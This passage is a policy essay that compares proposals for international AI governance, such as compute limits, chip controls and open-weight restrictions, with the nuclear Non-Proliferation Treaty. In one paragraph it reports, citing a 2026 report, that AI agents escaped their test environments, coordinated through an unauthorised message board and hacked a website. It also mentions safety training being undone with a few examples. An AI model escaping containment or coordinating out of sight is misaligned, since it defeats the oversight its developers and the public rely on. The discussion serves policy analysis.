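### Four proposals and what they are meant to avoid

"Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, deals with AI that would surpass human intelligence. In Hatz's summary of the strategy, rival states would deter one another from using such AI to seize dominance, because each could attack the others' computing centres. The United States would also use AI to become more competitive, and would guard advanced chips and model weights to keep dangerous AI from "rogue actors". Anyone with enough computers and a system's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run the system. The strategy is meant to avoid one state's bid for dominance and the spread of dangerous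 systems to rogue actors.

Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024) proposes an exchange closer to the NPT's. Members would regulate their own most advanced AI, share the benefits widely, and together restrict supplies of chips and other essential inputs to states that stayed out. A state that refused to join would therefore be worse off than if there were no agreement. The NPT's text did not penalize refusal in this way, though some suppliers later threatened to.

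*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button". Compute is the processing power needed to train or run AI. Governments would register advanced chips, license their production and sale, and inspect large data centres, so that nobody could train a system above an agreed limit. Without such a mechanism, the paper says, the leading companies "could cross critical danger thresholds as early as 2027–2028", a date it takes from a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. It also describes a "very real possibility of losing control over AI development".

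In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026), who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, warns about the possible effects of restricting open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. If governments restrict these models without offering a supervised alternative, Gomes expects users to turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers and systems that nobody monitors.

The disputes over the NPT suggest five questions to put to these proposals:

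- Does the forecast count who *could* build a dangerous system, or who *would*?
- Does it estimate what happens with the agreement as well as without it?
- Who chose the alternatives on offer?
- Do the leading powers' own obligations have dates?
- Does the comparison hold for a state that could go it alone?

### Who could build a dangerous system, and who would

The highest 1960s forecasts of how many countries would have nuclear weapons were close to the number of countries able to build them. A similar count for AI varies widely depending on what people are assumed to be doing.

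Few countries could train one of the most powerful systems. Gomes cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the United States has about three-quarters of the performance of the world's large AI computing clusters and China about 15 per cent, leaving about a tenth for everyone else. But many people could modify a system that someone else has trained. Researchers whom Gomes cites undid a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than 20 cents. By 2025 Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, hosted more than two million models. That count doesn't measure how many people want to do harm, just as a count of research reactors didn't measure how many governments wanted a bomb.

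The term "rogue actors" in "Superintelligence Strategy" identifies people by their intentions. Guarding chips and model weights limits what those people can do, but it also affects everyone else who needs the same chips. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many dangerous groups are held back only by a lack of equipment.

The forecast behind the Pause Button is about a handful of companies that can build more powerful systems and openly intend to, so, unlike the 1963 forecasts for Canada and Italy, it does not need to be discounted for lack of motivation. A company could also lose control of an AI system without wanting to, whereas no government ever built a bomb by accident. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised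 message board and hacked Hugging Face. A forecaster of such accidents needs to know how often systems escape control and how much damage they then do, rather than how many developers are malicious.

"As early as 2027–2028" is the early end of a range, just as 25 nuclear powers was the high end of Kennedy's, and it is easy to quote either as if it were the expected result. Nobody could say whether a company had crossed a "critical danger threshold" without first defining the term.

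### With an agreement and without one

In their executive summary, Al Ramiah and colleagues say when the danger might arrive without a pause, but not how much later it would arrive with one. The agreement's value is the difference between the two. In an invented example, the chance of an AI catastrophe over ten years is 10 per cent without an agreement and still 6 per cent with one, because some members cheat and the limit misses some dangerous systems. The agreement removes 4 percentage points of risk, although its supporters might speak as if it removed all 10.

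The 10 per cent may also be too high if companies and governments would take other steps without an agreement. MK (2026) notes in *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not* that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has called for slower progress so that safety work can catch up, and that the heads of rival companies backed him. If voluntary restraint alone brought the risk down to 8 per cent, the agreement would remove only 2 points. Such restraint might not last without an agreement, though, since a company that slows down by itself loses ground to the others.

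The effect of a limit on compute would also change over time. One figure in use is a total of 10²⁵ calculations for a training run. A cluster that can do 10²⁰ calculations a second, a figure that also appears in regulators' proposals, would reach this total in about 28 hours. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If the amount needed halved every year, to use an invented rate, then after three years a run at the limit would produce a system that once needed eight times as much computation. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore want experts to revise the limit whenever a model reaches a given standard with less compute than before. A government that joined would rely on those experts to keep up with the companies.

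Gomes comes closer to a comparison of outcomes, by setting three policies side by side.

| Policy | What Gomes expects |
|---|---|
| Restrict access and offer nothing else | Demand moves to smugglers, offshore providers and unmonitored systems |
| Restrict access, but subsidise monitored cloud computing | More activity stays where auditors can see it; determined evaders still leave |
| Let models spread, with checks built into the chips | Wide use, with monitoring where the computing takes place |

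The evidence for the first row is mixed. US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. This shows that some chips get past export controls, but not how many the controls kept out. Gomes also cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity managers, 69 per cent of whom suspected or knew that staff were using forbidden AI tools. But breaking office rules on public products is very different from evading a ban on dangerous systems. DeepSeek is the stronger example. In January 2025 the Chinese company, working under American chip restrictions, released an open-weight model that it said rivalled the leading ones at a fraction of the cost.

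Whether restriction backfires depends on how much activity it stops and how much more dangerous the rest becomes. Suppose 100 projects each have a 1 per cent chance of a serious accident, which gives one expected accident. If a restriction stops 60 of them and drives 40 underground, it does net harm only if each hidden project has more than a 2.5 per cent chance of an accident. If it stops just 10 and drives 90 underground, a rise to slightly over 1.1 per cent is enough. Gomes gives good reasons to think that some projects would go underground, but showing that restriction does net harm also requires estimates of how many projects would stop and how much riskier the hidden ones would become.

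The third policy has its own counterfactual. Its checks would work only on chips that contain them, and Gomes acknowledges that older hardware already in use is a problem.

### Who chooses the alternatives

In 1968 the superpowers could say that the choice was their treaty or none because only they knew what each had told the other. With AI, companies hold much of the private information, since they know best what their unreleased systems can do. On 23 September 2026 the UN Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. According to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026), executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face addressed it. Governments with no advanced AI industry had few means of checking what they heard. MK suggests placing independent evaluators inside the companies, with access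 to training systems and incident reports. This would let other governments test a claim that time is short.

The two leading powers, the United States and China, disagreed about whether there should be a global agreement. The Center on International Cooperation reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China called for shared governance.

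Other governments objected to the choice between slowing down and racing. At the same Council meeting, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, said he took calls to slow the most advanced AI seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects his remarks with those of ten other governments that month. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, said his country refused "to surrender our technological future to paranoia". India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to develop its own models. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted every state to have a chance to shape the rules, and South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, wanted Africa to have a stake in writing them.

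None of the eleven statements, as Jahangir and Hendrix quote them, mentions the NPT or "nuclear apartheid", though Dar's worry about gatekeeping resembles Jaswant Singh's complaint of 1998. Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, did compare AI with nuclear power at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. According to the Oman Observer's *At AI Summit, India tries to find a way*, he meant that both can destroy or do good. Ahmad draws the nuclear parallel more explicitly in a Pakistani magazine article, *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (2026), recalling President Eisenhower's offer to share peaceful nuclear technology and asking whether poorer countries will own AI or merely rent it.

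These governments are asking mostly for access and a voice, whereas the non-aligned states of the 1960s put more weight on limiting the great powers' arsenals. MK criticises the BRICS countries, which include Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, because their declaration of September 2026 called for access to AI and recognised its risks but asked for no restraint by the companies building the most powerful systems. If developing countries do not ask for such restraint, an agreement among the leading powers is less likely to include it.

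The host of a summit also affects which options governments discuss. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that the New Delhi summit, the first of its series in a developing country, discussed who controls the resources that AI depends on, which earlier summits on safety had not made a priority. Under the Pause Button, a council convened by the G7, the OECD or the UN would decide how many chips each buyer could have. Only the UN version would give most countries a seat. Al Ramiah and colleagues give the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan as examples of places that would set production quotas. China is not among them, and it might well see such a scheme the way Moscow saw the Baruch Plan.

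### What the leading powers would owe, and when

Article VI of the NPT committed the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament but set no deadline, and the treaty's members have argued about it ever since. "Superintelligence Strategy" proposes no such commitment for the leading AI powers. They would hold back because they feared sabotage, while the United States tried to stay ahead. States without advanced AI would therefore have no broken promise to cite if the leaders kept building it.

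"Chips for Peace" would require the leading states to regulate their own developers. The Pause Button goes further, with a limit that would apply to everyone but would stop the leaders first, because hardly anyone else can reach it. In this respect it is closer to India's 1967 demand that every country stop producing nuclear weapons than to the NPT.

Al Ramiah and colleagues nevertheless describe the NPT as an exchange of restrictions on weapons for access to peaceful technology, and do not mention Article VI. The omission matters because a halt to new training would let the leading companies keep the systems they already had. A cut-off in the 1960s would likewise have left the United States with its large stock of plutonium. Countries that were behind might ask for more, such as access to existing systems on good terms, or a date by which the leaders would share what they had learned.

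Al Ramiah and colleagues call the halt temporary, so a government would also want to know what would end it. Dates are hard to set because nobody knows when a system will become dangerous or when researchers will know how to make it safe. MK proposes instead that governments agree on levels of capability that trigger more testing or a temporary halt. These levels would be more definite than Article VI if outsiders could measure them, but whoever could revise them would control the timetable. MK adds that a pause must not become a way for American and Chinese companies to preserve their lead.

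Governments have so far asked for less. In September 2026 Finland and Norway launched an appeal for testing before release, independent evaluation, common standards and a study of a possible international institution. Norway's government said 22 leaders supported it at the launch. The summary by Jahangir and Hendrix gives no deadline for any of the four.

### States that could go it alone

Warnings that disaster will follow without an agreement are least persuasive to a government that expects to win the race to superintelligence. Suppose a leading state values restraint by everyone at 5 points, being the first to build a safe superintelligence at 10, and losing the race or losing control at 0. Racing is then better for that state than restraint if its chance of winning safely is above 50 per cent. Two rivals could both believe their chances are that high, even though at most one of them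 can be right.

A state with no advanced AI industry has no hope of the 10 points, so it should prefer an agreement, provided the agreement does not cut off the AI it already relies on. An agreement can therefore attract many members and still lack the two that matter most, the United States and China. The NPT could start without India because it already had the two superpowers. If either the United States or China stayed out of an agreement to limit advanced AI, the other would have to choose between falling behind and leaving the agreement.

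In the 1960s, the superpowers wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. A general pause on AI would require the United States and China to restrain themselves, which the NPT never got the superpowers to do. The two countries do share some interests. The Center on International Cooperation mentions a narrow agreement between them on AI incidents, and "Superintelligence Strategy" relies on their common interest in keeping dangerous systems from rogue groups. An agreement about rogue groups would be much closer to the NPT than a general pause would be, and probably easier to get.

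India's position has changed more since 1968 than its arguments have. At that time it could have built a bomb within a few years. Yadav (2026), in *The fable lesson*, argues that India cannot soon match the best AI models because it lacks the computing power and a domestic chip industry. The column responds to what it describes as an American order that Anthropic block foreign users from its newest model. Yadav thinks India's strength lies in its market, which is too large for any global AI company to ignore. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) also regard wider use of AI as a more immediate concern for India than a slowdown.

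A country that doesn't train its own model can still gain some independence by downloading an open-weight one and adapting it. There was no such middle option with nuclear weapons. Open-weight models make a country like India less dependent on the goodwill of the leaders in AI. They also weaken any agreement that offers access in return for restraint, because outsiders could get part of what members get without accepting the restraint.

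### Where the nuclear comparison weakens

Nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, and a country could give them up while keeping nuclear power. AI is useful in most parts of the economy, and the same chips and often the same model can be used for medical research and for cyberattacks. This makes it harder to write an equivalent of Article II for AI, and an overly broad restriction would do more harm. The Americans would not fully define the "manufacture" of a bomb even for Australia, and "dangerous AI" is a much vaguer term.

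Private companies also do most AI development. A government that signed the NPT was mostly promising to control its own programme and a small, heavily regulated industry, whereas an AI agreement would require it to restrict valuable products made by companies that lobby it.

The pace of change is different too. The NPT took twelve years from Ireland's first efforts to its entry into force. Al Ramiah and colleagues write that the computing power used to train the top models grew 1.5 billion times in fourteen years, or about 4.5 times a year. If an AI treaty took as long as the NPT, that computing power would grow some 70 million times at the same rate before the treaty entered into force.

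Chips are most like fissile material, because advanced AI needs many of them and only a few companies can make them. But chips are portable, factories make millions of AI chips a year, and they give off no radiation for inspectors to detect. The greater difficulty comes after training, because a model's weights, unlike plutonium, can be copied without limit, and controls on chips do little to stop people from using the copies. Hatz reports that Girish Sastry and colleagues (2024), in a study of compute, accept these limits and borrow only the logic of controlling a scarce input. Mauricio Baker (2023) is more hopeful, and argues that governments could reduce verification problems to a level they have handled before if they focus on chips and develop the methods early.

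AI has had no disaster like Hiroshima to convince governments of the danger either. Governments are paying more attention to AI, though. According to the Center on International Cooperation, 128 of 194 speeches in the General Assembly's 2026 debate mentioned it, up from five in 2022. But a speech could mention AI without expressing alarm, and the 128 include Nigeria's, which warned against paranoia.

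### Can a poor model still be a useful warning?

Hatz replies to critics of the analogy that a precedent can be useful without being copied. Nuclear history can supply concepts such as deterrence, make bold proposals seem less outlandish, and warn against mistakes. Sometimes the lesson comes from a difference between nuclear technology and AI, as when writers study the IAEA and conclude that inspectors could not track software the way they track uranium. Toby Ord (2022) notes that Soviet spies obtained the key ideas of the American bomb project despite wartime secrecy, and warns AI developers not to put off safety work in the belief that they will have a long lead at the end.

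This is a good reply to people who reject the comparison merely because AI is not a bomb. But it does not show that every warning is sound, because many depend on what would have happened otherwise. The claim that the Baruch Plan failed because it was unfair implies that a fairer plan might have succeeded, but Stalin might have refused that one too. Al Ramiah and colleagues call the NPT and its inspectors the most successful model for preventing catastrophic misuse of nuclear technology. They cite the treaty's 191 members and the discoveries in Iran and North Korea, but membership does not prove restraint, since Iraq was a member while it sought nuclear weapons before 1991. Ord himself notes that history offers no direct counterfactuals, and other writers in Hatz's review point out that there has been only one nuclear age to learn from.

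Warnings about how people reason need less support, because they would hold even if the treaty had never stopped a country from building a bomb. McNamara's table shows that a country able to build a bomb might not want one, and the drafting of Article VI shows that a promise without a date is hard to enforce.
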